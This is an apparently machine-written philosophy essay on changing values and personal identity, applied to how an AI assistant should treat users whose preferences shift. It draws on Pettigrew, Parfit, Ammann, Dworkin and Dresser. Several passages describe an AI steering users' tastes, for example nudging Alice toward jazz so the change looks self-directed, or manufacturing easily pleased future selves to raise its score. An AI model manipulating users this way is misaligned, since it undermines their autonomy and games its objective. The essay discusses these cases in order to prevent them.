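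But the example is persuasive partly because the pill would make Gandhi want to kill people. Suppose instead that it would make him love collecting stamps. He might still refuse it, and nobody should give it to him without his consent, but it is much less clear that an assistant should keep ignoring his interest in stamps once he has it. His refusal is a good reason not to cause the change, but a weaker reason not to follow his new values if the change happens anyway. A woman whose husband dies may come to care about quite different things, though she would not have chosen to lose him. If her assistant strictly required her earlier self's approval, it would keep serving the priorities she had while he was alive.

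The earlier self may also be unable to judge the life the later self would lead. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches someone what they could not have learned any other way, and *personally transformative* if it changes their core preferences or how they experience being themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love for the first time as an example of both. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (Sebo and Paul, 2021) says that these experiences change what people care about in ways they can't fully anticipate, which limits how far they can plan rationally. If Alice has never had a close group of friends, her opinion in January of a life centered on long dinners with friends is partly a guess.

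In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) replies that a person can still choose rationally by relying on what others say about the experience. She also considers the worry that parents are unreliable witnesses because they are thinking of how glad they are that their own children exist. An AI could gather far more testimony than a friend could, but it would also decide whose testimony to pass on.

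Testimony can make up for some of what the earlier self doesn't know. It doesn't settle the adoption case, because the person deciding whether to adopt has already listened to parents, believes them and still prefers not to have children. The person knows that their preference would reverse but doesn't see why that should count in favour of adopting now, and Gandhi could say the same about taking the pill.

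The philosopher Agnes Callard describes a kind of change that an earlier self can approve without fully understanding it. In what she calls *aspiration*, someone works towards caring about something they can't yet fully appreciate. For example, they may take a class in classical music with only a faint sense of what there is to hear. Callard calls their reasons "proleptic", meaning that they rest on a value the person only partly grasps, and she argues that acting on them is rational.

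This suggests a better question for Alice's assistant to ask her in January. She would probably say no if it asked whether she wanted to become someone who ranks long dinners above a long life, but she might well say yes if it asked whether she wanted to spend more evenings with friends and see what she came to think. She would be approving the attempt and leaving the result open. Such a question helps only people who have some idea of what they might be missing, so it would not help Charlie, who endorses his unhealthy patterns of thought and sees nothing to explore beyond them.

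### Asking both times

Since each self can be a poor judge, an obvious remedy is to require both to approve. This rule blocks the adoption nudge and Deborah's early pregnancy, because the earlier self objects. It also stops the assistant from pushing Derek into poetry, because the later Derek objects.

Pettigrew shows that a change can pass even this test and still seem a mistake. In a case he takes from the philosopher Krister Bykvist, someone without children values both possible lives highly and slightly prefers being a parent. If they adopt, they will come to value both lives very little, but will still slightly prefer being a parent. Pettigrew gives these numbers:

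| When the person judges | Value of a child-free life | Value of life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |
| After deciding not to adopt | 120 | 128 |

Suppose a person wants to adopt a child, and will be glad if they do and regret it if they don't. They would then approve of a nudge towards adoption whenever they were asked. But they would value their life at 12 if they adopted and at 120, with a slight regret, if they remained child-free. Pettigrew thinks that remaining child-free would be better for them and that it would be wrong to nudge them towards adoption.

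The test fails because it considers only which life each self prefers, and not how much each self values the life they actually have. Adopting lowers that value sharply. Carroll and colleagues' objection to real-time reward uses the opposite case. A woman would rather an AI left her alone, both before and after it influences her, even though the influence raises all her scores. Anyone who thinks the AI should leave her alone is putting preferences ahead of totals, while anyone who thinks Pettigrew's person should not adopt is putting totals ahead of preferences.

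A defender of the test could reject Pettigrew's verdict by denying that 12 points after adopting mean the same as 12 points before, since a tired parent may use the scale differently. But even without a precise scale, most people would see something wrong with a choice that leaves someone caring little for any life open to them. Pettigrew proposes keeping both questions but answering them with a weighted combination of the values of all the person's selves.

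Requiring both approvals also blocks changes that many people would welcome. The answers below take each story at face value, without giving anyone extra facts or more time to think:

| Change | Does the earlier self approve? | Does the later self approve? |
|---|---|---|
| Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist | No | Yes |
| Diana's trainer gets her off the sofa | No | Yes |
| A contented child-free person adopts | No | Yes |
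| Deborah conceives now | No | Yes |
| Gandhi takes the pill | No | Yes |
| Derek becomes a poet | Yes | No |
| Pettigrew's unhappy parent adopts | Yes | Yes |

An AI that needs only the later self's approval may make any change on this list except turning Derek into a poet. An AI that needs the earlier self's approval, or both selves' approval, has to leave Diana on the sofa. Both selves approve only one of the changes, and it leaves the person with a life they hardly value.

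### Judging how the change happened

Nora Ammann argues that preventing legitimate change is itself a harm, and proposes judging a change by how it comes about. She compares two people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and gradually comes to love the music. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses psychological techniques and mind-altering drugs to make its members love it.

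Daniel and Elsa end up with the same new value, and both are presumably glad to have it. For Ammann, the difference is *self-determination*, meaning how far the person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have given up at any point. Elsa may have gone to the first meeting freely, but the cult's methods then undermined her ability to leave. This criterion can be applied without deciding whether loving jazz is good or relying on approval that the process itself produced.

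It could also distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. Diana has a good deal of control over what happens to her if she hired the trainer, knows its goal and can switch it off. Bob had much less if he opened an app to pass the time and a recommender system showed him conspiracy videos.

Ammann includes a less clear case that resembles Bob's. A recommender system shows Finley many videos about the joys of jazz, and within a few weeks Finley is obsessed. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley had no prior inkling that jazz was worth pursuing, the company's economic interests shaped the recommendations, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use. Ammann presents self-determination as a starting point for an account of legitimacy, and she counts this change as neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Much of what an AI assistant does to people's tastes would probably fall into the same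 category.

Freely choosing a process is sometimes not enough to make the resulting change legitimate. Someone with depression who decides to take an antidepressant may come to care about things again, and most people would regard that change as legitimate even though a drug caused it. If the same pill unexpectedly made them psychotic, their decision would have been just as free, but an assistant should hardly defer to the values that resulted. One might add that the person has to know roughly where the process leads. That condition is hard to meet because, as Paul argues, people often don't know this about the most important changes.

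The two parts of Ammann's criterion can also conflict. Suppose someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% more like a murderer. He could do a lot of good with the money, but he foresees that the pill will make him slightly more willing to take another, and then another. So he first signs an agreement that prevents him from taking a second. When he later wants one, he can't change course, even though he chose this arrangement freely.

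If legitimacy requires that people can always change course, Gandhi's agreement is illegitimate, and so is Alice's January request if her assistant holds her to it. If only the original choice matters, Elsa cannot object to the cult if she knew when she joined that it would not let her leave. Some worthwhile changes may also need a commitment, like crossing a rope bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous.

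A designer could try to solve this by looking at who sets the limits and why. Gandhi limits himself to protect what he already cares about, while the cult limits Elsa for its own purposes. That helps with these two cases, but it gives earlier selves a lot of power over later ones. Ammann accepts that requiring legitimacy means giving up some good changes. For example, it would rule out pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless the people affected somehow had a say. She prefers losing those changes to the risks of not requiring legitimacy.

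Self-determination also cannot mean that people create their values from nothing. Pettigrew points out that everyone starts with ends they did not choose, which came from their family, friends, society and the media. Some philosophers therefore say that a person is autonomous if they endorse their ends after reflecting on how those ends arose. But the contented new parent could endorse their ends in this way even knowing that the government had nudged them. Pettigrew concludes that the wrong in that case is letting the government, or any actor with great power over people's lives, shape what they want.

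On this view, the same influence can be acceptable from one source but not from another. It is acceptable for Daniel's friend to press him to go to concerts every week. A company whose assistant talks to hundreds of millions of people has far more power over what people come to love, so it has more reason to hold back, even if its assistant is as gentle in each conversation as the friend is.

### Writing the test into an AI

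Bob's and Diana's stories are formally identical, so an AI following a rule that uses only the formal description cannot encourage Diana and leave Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if every such case has a single right answer, it may not be possible to find it from the mathematical structure alone.

Endorsement tests have the same limitation, because Bob's answers before and after the change also match Diana's. An AI could predict those answers perfectly and still have no basis for treating the two differently.

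One reply is that the formal description leaves out too much. It has a single action for influencing the person, but a fuller description could distinguish lying to Bob from showing him evidence, or record that Diana had asked for encouragement. Carroll and colleagues consider this reply but doubt that designers could include everything relevant in practice, or get people to express it all as scores.

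The reply does show that a formal rule can apply a standard of legitimate influence once people have chosen one. A rule that scores whole histories could penalise lies heavily, for example, but somebody has to decide which features of the history to record and how much each one matters.

For a narrow product, designers may be able to choose the rule by hand. The makers of an exercise app know roughly what their users signed up for. Carroll and colleagues contrast such simple cases with social media, where any choice of content will influence people in some way, perhaps towards a hobby, a holiday or a political party. They expect that it will often be too hard to write one rule that works acceptably in all such situations. A general-purpose assistant must handle at least as wide a range of situations.

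Designers could instead collect people's judgments about cases like those of Daniel, Elsa and Finley, train a model to predict them, and penalise the AI for any influence that the model classes as illegitimate. People would disagree about Finley, so the designers would have to decide whose judgments to use.

The AI might also learn to produce changes that merely look self-determined. Suppose Alice's assistant scores better if she comes to love jazz, perhaps because jazz fans are easy to please. It mentions a musician now and then until she becomes curious. After that it only answers her questions, and she can drop the subject whenever she likes. A record of her choices would look much like Daniel's, although the assistant chose jazz before she had any interest in it.

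A test of process can catch this only if it covers the assistant's reasons as well as Alice's choices. It could ask whether the assistant would have made the same suggestions if it had nothing to gain from her loving jazz. Designers can't easily tell this from a transcript, but they can influence it through the objective they give the assistant. Path-specific objectives, which give an AI no credit for effects that come through changes in the person, would remove much of its reason to steer her. The test would then mostly cover changes the assistant caused by accident, which should be easier to judge than changes designed to pass the test.

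## Should all of a person's selves count at once?

An endorsement test asks one or two versions of a person to approve a change. A designer who does not trust any of them to decide alone could instead consult every version at once, by giving each a veto or averaging their views.

### A veto for every self

Carroll and colleagues propose a veto based on a condition they call *unambiguous desirability*. To check whether a policy π meets it, the designer takes one cognitive state θ that the person could reach and uses that state's reward function to score every step. The expected total is EU_θ(π). The designer then scores the policy of doing nothing, π₀, in the same way, and repeats the comparison for all the other states. The policy passes if

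EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every reachable θ.

A policy passes only if every version of the person that the AI could bring about rates it at least as highly as inaction. If several policies pass, an AI following the *ParetoUD* rule picks one that is Pareto efficient, which means that no other passing policy is better for one version of the person and at least as good for all the others.

In Bob's case, only inaction passes. Natural Bob loses 110 points each time the system shows him conspiracy content (−100) instead of doing nothing (10). Converted Bob gains 200 points each time, but that can't override natural Bob's veto. The result is the same if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, because he could still return to his natural state. Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, so her trainer also has to do nothing and leave her on the sofa.

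The rule permits more when every version prefers the same option to inaction. Suppose the system can also show football highlights, which natural Bob scores at 15 per step and converted Bob at −60. Both prefer this to nothing, so the system no longer has to stay idle.

But the rule compares totals, so it can allow a plan that turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist for a while. Over 23 steps, inaction gives natural Bob 230 points. A plan with 22 steps of football highlights and one of conspiracy content also gives him 230, because the highlights make up for the conversion. Converted Bob prefers this plan to inaction, so it passes, and it is also Pareto efficient.

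Carroll and colleagues think the rule's main drawback is its caution. If an AI can do nothing that every version of the person would welcome, they suggest asking whether anyone should build it. That seems reasonable for a recommender whose only content is conspiracy videos, but less so for an AI personal trainer.

The rule also becomes stricter as an AI becomes more capable, because every version of the person the AI could create gets a veto, even versions it would never choose to create. If Alice's assistant were persuasive enough to make her despise her friends, the version of her who despised them could veto a reminder about a friend's birthday.

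### Averaging the selves

People rarely let every possible future self veto their plans. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a group of selves at different times. He had struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that becoming a parent might change what he valued. His 2021 summary for Open for Debate, also titled *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes the present self as holding power on the group's behalf and later handing it on. Because the present self's decisions affect future selves, it owes their values some consideration.

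His rule adapts expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, in which a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. Pettigrew keeps the present self's probabilities, because sensible present beliefs already take into account what the person knows about their beliefs at other times. But he replaces the present self's value for each outcome with a weighted average:

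U(outcome) = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ.

Here Uᵢ is the value that the self at time i gives to the whole outcome, and the weights α add up to 1.

Suppose Sam has no children and values a child-free life at 10 and parenthood at 4. After becoming a parent, Sam would value a child-free life at 3 and parenthood at 9. Sam gives the present self a weight of 0.6 and the future self a weight of 0.4. Parenthood then scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.0.

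The score for a child-free life depends on which future selves count. If the future parent counts in both outcomes, the score is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2. But if Sam remains child-free, that parent will never exist. If we count only the selves who would live the child-free life, and assume that Sam's values stay the same without a child, the score is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10.

Pettigrew counts only the selves who exist in each outcome. In his main example, Aneri is choosing between joining the police and working in conservation. She values police work at 3 now but would value it at 10 after joining, and she values conservation at 5. Pettigrew scores joining the police at 3α + 10(1 − α), where α is the weight of her present self, and conservation at 5. As a police officer she would value conservation at 1, but he leaves this number out because she never becomes an officer if she chooses conservation.

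One reason for averaging is that putting any single self in charge causes problems. If the present self were in charge, a person could never move beyond their current values unless doing so served those values, which is the main objection to relying on a snapshot of their values. Pettigrew also averages values instead of counting which option each self ranks first, because a ranking doesn't show how strong a preference is.

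Pettigrew favors weighted averages over other formulas because he thinks a compromise should stay as close as possible to the selves it represents. Suppose Sam's present self and the future parent compromise by valuing each life at 5. On a graph with one axis for each life, this compromise lies 5.1 units from the present self's ratings and 4.5 from the future parent's. An equal average values each life at 6.5 and lies 4.3 units from both, so it is closer to each of them. Pettigrew relies on a theorem that weighted averages are the only compromises that can't be moved closer to every self at once. The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be.

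### When an AI can change the scores

Now suppose an AI can make the future parent more enthusiastic, so that they value parenthood at 20 instead of 9. Sam's present self values it no more than before.

| Future parent's value for parenthood | Score for parenthood | Child-free life, counting the future parent in both outcomes | Child-free life, counting only the selves who live it |
|---|---|---|---|
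| 9 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 10 |
| 20 | 10.4 | 7.2 | 10 |

Parenthood now wins on both readings. The future parent's enthusiasm has to exceed 19 on Pettigrew's reading and only 12 on the other, but as long as the future self has any weight, enough enthusiasm will make parenthood win. An AI that maximizes the average therefore has the same reason to create easily pleased selves as one that maximizes real-time reward. A veto is safer in this respect, since present Sam would object to parenthood however much the future parent loved it.

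Pettigrew accepts a similar result in his paper on nudging. The contented child-free person in his adoption example would come to value parenthood at 128. If they give their present self three-quarters of the weight, adopting scores 38 and remaining child-free scores 12. He concludes that the government may nudge them towards adopting, provided that the weights are their own and that their weighted average after adopting also favours it. With the same weights, he rejects the adoption that both selves would approve but that leaves the parent caring little for any life, because it scores 99 and not adopting scores 120.

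He reasons that people choose on behalf of all their selves, so the values of the selves they will become should count too. That is a good reason for a person to adopt a child even if they are reluctant now, but a weaker reason to reward an AI for raising the average, because the AI would have an incentive to find whichever change produces a 128. A designer could count only the selves who would have developed without the AI, but a trainer would again have no reason to help Diana.

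### Do the selves share a scale?

Averaging makes sense only if a point means the same for each self. Pettigrew thinks the numbers measure something real, the strength of a desire, which shows in how much a person will risk to satisfy it. Someone who risks their life to get a university education presumably wants it very much. But these choices show only how one self's desires compare with each other, not how that self's scale compares with another's, just as a reading of 20 degrees means little until we know whether it is in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

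On Pettigrew's reading, the result depends on where each scale starts. Suppose the future parent's scale starts in the wrong place, so both of their ratings should be 11 points higher. If the future parent counted in both outcomes, both scores would rise by 4.4 and a child-free life would still win. If they count only in parenthood, only that score rises, from 6.0 to 10.4, and parenthood wins. So a measurement error can have the same effect as an AI that manufactures enthusiasm.

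One simple remedy is to give each self's worst outcome a value of 0 and its best a value of 1. Pettigrew objects that people could then raise the value of a lemon ice cream just by imagining a worse outcome. He also doubts that people can always put their selves' values on a common scale by imagining themselves as their future selves, since some experiences, such as parenthood, may be too unfamiliar to imagine.

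He proposes comparing differences instead. Sam originally valued parenthood at 4 and a child-free life at 10, a difference of 6. If Sam later judges that parenthood has gained value equal to that difference, its new value is 4 + 6 = 10. A second such comparison, for another outcome, determines the rest of the scale.

People can probably make rough judgments like this about changes they have lived through. But an AI planning ahead would have to predict those judgments for a parent who doesn't exist yet. If it waited and asked, it might already have influenced the person answering.

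### Who sets the weights?

Pettigrew finds few strict rules for setting the weights. He argues that people owe each of their selves some weight by default, though they may ignore one whose values they find morally abhorrent. They might owe more to the selves a decision affects most. Beyond that, they may favour their present self and the selves they identify with. He doesn't require equal weights, because these could leave people feeling alienated from their own decisions.

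These choices can decide the outcome. If the future parent's enthusiasm is 20, parenthood wins when Sam's present self has a weight of 0.6, but loses with a score of 9.6 when that weight is 0.65.

Burri's *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022) objects that Pettigrew's theory gives little practical guidance. In one of the book's cases, Fernando can commit a tenth of his pension to charity, but he knows that once he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew favours the commitment because Fernando is more closely connected to his present self than to his retired self. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will prefer charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should choose the portraits, though it seems at least as reasonable to give more weight to her morally better future self.

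Pettigrew's theory can accommodate that view too, which illustrates Burri's point that the theory's conclusions depend mostly on the weights, which it leaves open. Burri still recommends the book, doubting that any decision theory could do much better. Pettigrew says he is offering considerations for people to reflect on when they set their weights. That may be enough for someone deciding whether to adopt, but an AI needs numbers. Pettigrew suggests that outsiders could estimate them from what people say and their past choices, though he accepts that many people have never settled on any weights.

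The weights also change. Sam will probably give a parent's values more weight after having a child. Pettigrew replies that someone who chooses for a group must give its members' interests due weight but needn't use the weights they would have chosen. This lets Sam decide now without an endless regress. But it doesn't settle whether the AI should use the weights Sam sets before or after having a child, so a designer still has to choose a date.

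### What do people owe their past selves?

Pettigrew's average can also include past selves. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision now partly on what one wanted ten years ago. Critics of Brandt's view describe Bill, a lifelong atheist who wants a priest on his deathbed. If only his present and future wishes matter, he should call one, which strikes many people as wrong. Pettigrew agrees that he shouldn't, but thinks the case proves nothing about past selves. He thinks Bill still has his old values, and terror is stopping him from acting on them. Alice's assistant might interpret an order she places when tired and hungry the same way.

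Pettigrew's own example is Blandine, who spent years wanting to be a musician. She gave up time with her friends to practise, and also to study so that she would have other skills to earn a living with. Two weeks ago her values changed abruptly, and now she most wants to study physics. She receives a university place and an invitation to join a band on the same day. Pettigrew compares her to a young woman whose late grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and hoped she would go to university. The granddaughter could reasonably give that hope some weight, and he thinks Blandine may likewise give some weight to the values of the past selves who made her university place possible.

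One objection is that the grandmother died still holding her hope, while Blandine abandoned hers. Pettigrew replies that if a person is a group of selves, none of Blandine's past selves changed their minds either. They ceased to exist with their values intact, and a new self with different values took over. This reply depends on taking the idea of a group of selves quite literally, and someone who thinks of Blandine as one person who changed her mind has little reason to accept it.

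He goes further and argues that people are sometimes obliged to give past selves weight, if they have justly benefited from those selves' sacrifices. Such an obligation could let someone gain influence over another person by doing them favours. To prevent that, he counts an act as a sacrifice only if the person doing it expects no benefit in return and would get none even if their plan succeeded.

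That condition limits what Alice's January self can claim. Suppose she gave up meals she loved so that she would later be healthy enough to live however she chose. In June, Alice is then obliged to give her January wishes some extra weight. But if she gave up the meals so that she would still be keeping to the diet in June, Pettigrew would call the sacrifice an investment, and it creates no such obligation.

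## Is a radically changed person still the one the AI should serve?

Weighing Alice's past wishes against her future ones assumes that both belong to one person. After several decades or a severe brain injury, that can seem doubtful. An assistant that took its instructions from a young Alice might have to decide whether the old woman it now works for can cancel them.

### Direct links and chains of links

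*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) distinguishes two ways a person can be linked to an earlier self. *Psychological connectedness* means direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or still having the same belief or desire. There may be thousands of these links or only one, so connectedness comes in degrees. *Psychological continuity* means a chain of overlapping links. Alice at fifty may remember nothing of a particular day when she was thirty, but a chain of memories joins her to that day if, on each day since, she could remember the day before.

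Suppose Alice has 1,000 memories, intentions, beliefs and traits today. Each day she loses one in every thousand of those that remain, and gains new ones in their place. Tomorrow she will have 999 of today's. After a year she will have about 694, after ten years about 26, and after twenty years probably none. Real memories and traits don't fade at a steady rate, but the example shows how someone can change very little each day and still end up with almost nothing in common with their earlier self.

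For Parfit, the chain holds if, from each day to the next, a person keeps at least half as many links as nearly everyone does. Alice at fifty is therefore continuous with Alice at thirty. But suppose an accident destroyed 600 of her 1,000 links overnight. The chain would break, even though the 400 she kept are far more than survive ten ordinary years. An assistant told to serve whoever is continuous with Alice would then stop serving the injured woman, who might still remember asking for its help.

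Parfit also describes a rival view, on which Alice remains the same person as long as enough of her brain survives as the brain of a living person, so she is Alice in both cases. He thought such disputes could be empty. In *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973), he compares a person to a nation. It may be unclear whether England survived the Norman Conquest as the same nation, but someone who knows what happened to its people and institutions has nothing left to discover. If he is right, a designer should focus less on whether the old woman is "really" Alice and more on how much authority the remaining links give Alice's earlier instructions.

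### The Russian who distrusted his older self

Parfit's best-known example of a promise to an earlier self concerns a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife consents to revoke it, and he asks her to promise not to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he does lose them, and he asks her to revoke the document.

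Normally, someone who has received a promise can release the person who made it. Parfit compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later contrary order. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. A smoker who has asked a friend to refuse them cigarettes can't cancel the arrangement by begging for one, but that is because addiction clouds the smoker's judgement, and nothing clouds the middle-aged Russian's.

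Parfit nevertheless concludes that the wife can reasonably think she is still bound. She made her promise to the young man, and only he could release her, but he in a sense ceased to exist when he lost his ideals. Her promise is like one made to a dying man to look after his children, because nobody can release her from that promise after he dies.

Parfit says that his view of identity makes such conclusions more plausible but does not entail them. He also considers the worry that people could escape their commitments by talking of past selves, like a bank robber who blames this morning's robbery on an earlier self. He replies that others could more plausibly say, "It was you." The wife, by contrast, sincerely believes that the man she married has gone, and she didn't adopt that belief for convenience.

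Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, points out that Parfit also thinks people can bind only their present selves by a promise. If the older Russian is a different self, the young man had no right to sign away the land that the other self would inherit. Beck adds that twenty years will have changed the wife too, so perhaps her promise no longer binds her. The husband also keeps many of his memories, traits and projects. She made her promise to the whole young man, not only to the socialist in him, so the older man should keep some power to release her.

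This last objection is hard for Parfit to resist, because it relies on his own claim that connectedness comes in degrees. A man who has lost his politics but kept much else should not lose all his authority over the promise. The first objection matters more for Alice, because her instruction is about what she herself will eat, while the Russian's is about giving land to others. If Alice at fifty is a different self, then Alice at thirty was deciding what someone else would eat.

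### Margo's directive

Doctors and lawyers face a version of this problem with *advance directives*, in which people say how they want to be treated if they become unable to decide. The most famous example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met when he was a medical student. Carter (2022) recounts in *Advance Directives* that she painted the same picture every day, read a mystery novel in no apparent order and didn't seem to remember people's names. Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked readers to imagine that, before her illness, she had signed a directive refusing lifesaving treatment if she developed dementia. Suppose she now has pneumonia that antibiotics would cure.

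Dworkin thought that doctors should follow the directive. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (Dworkin, 1986), he argues that we should respect even choices that harm the person making them, because autonomy lets people shape their lives by their own values. People's knowledge of what is best for them can't be the only reason, since society also lets people smoke when they themselves think they should stop. In his view, someone with serious dementia can no longer shape their life this way, so autonomy is a reason to respect the choices they made earlier but not the ones they make now. He calls this *precedent autonomy*.

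Dworkin illustrates this with a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later asks for one. If he pleads for blood while he is competent, doctors should give it to him, because he has made a new decision. But suppose the accident that made him need blood has also temporarily deranged him, and he will be appalled by the transfusion when he recovers. Dworkin thinks that giving him blood would then violate his autonomy, because a past decision stands unless the person changed their mind while competent.

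Dworkin admits that this has "austere consequences", since doctors would have to refuse treatment even to a patient who begged to live. He accepts that they may find this inhumane and treat the patient anyway, but says they would then violate the patient's autonomy. He later argued that following the directive would also be good for Margo. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, he distinguished interests in pleasant experiences from "critical" interests in what a person values. A sailor may care that his boat survives, and someone can preserve it for his sake even after he dies. Dworkin thought Margo likewise still has an interest in avoiding a life with dementia, though she can no longer understand that interest.

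The law professor Rebecca Dresser has two replies. In *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients* (Dresser, 1986), she suggests that someone's interests can change so radically that we could say a different person exists. The directive would then be one person's instruction about another's life. Her second reply applies even if Margo is the same person. People often revise their idea of a life worth living as they lose abilities. A competent patient can update their instructions, but Margo can't, so her directive may no longer serve her. Dresser wants the patient's present interests to guide decisions. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (Dresser, 1995), she argues that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives.

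Dale defends Dworkin in *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*. Dale says that children change enormously as they grow up, yet nobody concludes that new people have replaced them. This is a good answer to Dresser's first reply, but it doesn't address the second. To that, Dale responds that people constantly make decisions without knowing how they will turn out, and that Margo may have cared more about the shape of her life than about whether she would enjoy its last part. That is possible, but most people can later regret a decision and change course, while a directive takes effect only when its author can no longer do so.

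### A new person, or the same person with new authority?

Buchanan (1988) argues in *Advance directives and the personal identity problem* that severe dementia destroys what it takes to be a person, so no new person exists whose rights could conflict with the earlier person's advance directive. He and Dan Brock later compared the earlier person's control over such a patient to people's control over what happens to their corpses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this controversial because the patient, unlike a corpse, is conscious.

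*Respecting the Margins of Agency* (Jaworska, 1999) instead challenges Dworkin's claim that patients like Margo have lost the ability that matters. Someone in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may be too confused to plan a day but still care deeply about their family. Jaworska distinguishes valuing something from merely wanting it. When people value something, they think they are right to value it, their self-worth depends on it, and they want it to happen whether or not they experience it. She argues that anyone who can still value things keeps their authority, and that others should help them act on those values.

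Carter suggests a reply on Dworkin's behalf. Someone who has taken a hallucinogenic drug might express values that nobody should treat as genuinely theirs, and dementia alters the mind too. Carter rejects this reply because it assumes that a person's real values are those that fit a coherent life story, and few people have such a story. Carter, for example, was once sure that life would be incomplete without a career in music, but later gave up that belief. If values can be genuine without fitting such a story, Margo's contentment can count as her own view of her life. Carter would therefore overrule the directive when a painless treatment could save her.

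| Position | Is the later patient the same person? | Who or what should guide the patient's care? |
|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | Yes | The earlier person's decision |
| Dresser's first reply | Perhaps not | The later person |
| Dresser's second reply | Either way | The patient's present interests |
| Buchanan, on severe dementia | No, because no person remains | The earlier person's decision |
| Jaworska | Yes | The later patient, while they can still value things |

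Dworkin and Jaworska agree that Margo is still the same person after developing dementia, but disagree about which of her wishes to follow. Dworkin and Buchanan both support the earlier decision, though they disagree about whether the person survives dementia. Identity still matters to some of the arguments, and Dworkin says he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if personal identity didn't survive dementia. But proving that Margo is the same person would not show that doctors should let her die.

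Jeff McMahan takes a middle position. He thinks Margo could remain the same individual, but that a person has less reason to care about a later self who is only weakly connected to them. When the earlier and later selves conflict, he still sides with the earlier one, because she lived the longer and more unified part of the life. Ott (2009), in *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, argues that this is inconsistent, because if weaker connections give the earlier Margo less reason to care about the later one, they should also reduce her directive's authority.

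### Predicting what a patient would have chosen

According to Dresser (2004), in *Treatment Decisions for Dementia Patients*, relatively few patients have directives, and most of those only name someone to decide for them. When a patient has left no clear instructions, relatives and doctors often use *substituted judgment*, trying to work out what the patient would choose if they were able to. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed helping them with a personalised patient preference predictor, a language model trained on a person's own writing, medical records and past choices to predict which treatment they would want.

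Such a tool seems most useful for unconscious patients, who have no current wishes that could conflict with their earlier ones. It would help much less with Margo, because even a perfect prediction of what she would have said before her illness would only repeat her directive. The dispute is about whether those earlier wishes should decide her treatment.

A prediction may also have less authority than a directive. Dworkin insists that precedent autonomy requires an actual decision about the situation the patient is now in. He says autonomy lets people shape their own lives, but doesn't let others make whatever choices seem most in character for them. He would use a guess about what the patient would have wanted only as evidence of what is good for the patient. On this view, a more accurate prediction is better evidence, but acting on it still isn't an exercise of the patient's autonomy.

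Dresser warns that substituted judgment can also hide other people's wishes. In 1980, a Massachusetts court allowed doctors to stop dialysis for a conscious 78-year-old man with dementia, relying on his wife and son's claims about what he would have wanted. Dresser points out that the court's opinion gave no clear evidence of his earlier wishes, and that he had accepted dialysis while he was apparently competent. A model trained on his own words might have given the court reason to doubt his family's account. But someone has to choose which of a patient's words to train the model on and how to describe the treatment to it, and a relative with something to gain could influence both choices.

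### Gradual and sudden change

Suppose Alice tells her assistant at thirty to keep her on a strict diet for life. At fifty, still clear-headed, she tells it to stop. She may have few direct links left to her thirty-year-old self, but none of the positions on Margo gives the assistant a reason to refuse. Even Dworkin puts earlier decisions first only when people have lost the ability to run their own lives. His arguments therefore support following Alice's values as they change while she is competent, and returning to her earlier decisions only if she loses that ability.

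They would also make it harder for Alice to bind herself against temptation. Dworkin thinks that giving in to temptation can be an exercise of autonomy, so he would give blood to a competent Jehovah's Witness who asked for it, even if he were sure to regret it the next day. Parfit would let a friend keep refusing the smoker's requests. An assistant that followed Dworkin might accept Alice's order for fast food on a tired evening, while one that followed Parfit could wait until she was thinking clearly.

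Ott's argument suggests that an old instruction might lose force gradually as the psychological links to the person who gave it disappear, much as Pettigrew's weighted average can give less weight to distant selves. Nobody would then have to name the day when Alice becomes someone else. But nobody knows how to count these links or how much each one should matter. If the assistant made the estimate itself, it could also conclude that an inconvenient instruction had lost force sooner than others.

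A sudden change need not reduce Alice's authority at all. Parfit mentions the pleasure-seeking Italian youth who became St Francis. If Alice had a similar conversion and could explain her new priorities clearly, the speed of the change would give the assistant reason to ask whether it was likely to last, especially before giving away her savings, but no reason to treat her as incompetent.

An accident that left Alice confused would be different. If doctors expected her to recover, the assistant could follow her earlier decisions until then and avoid anything irreversible, as in the case of the deranged Witness. If the damage were permanent, Dworkin would give authority to her earlier instructions. Jaworska would have the assistant find out what she still valued and help her achieve it. Dresser would ask what was good for her now, and a diet she had chosen to prepare for a long and active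 life might only take away one of her few remaining pleasures.

### Could an AI escape an instruction by changing the person who gave it?

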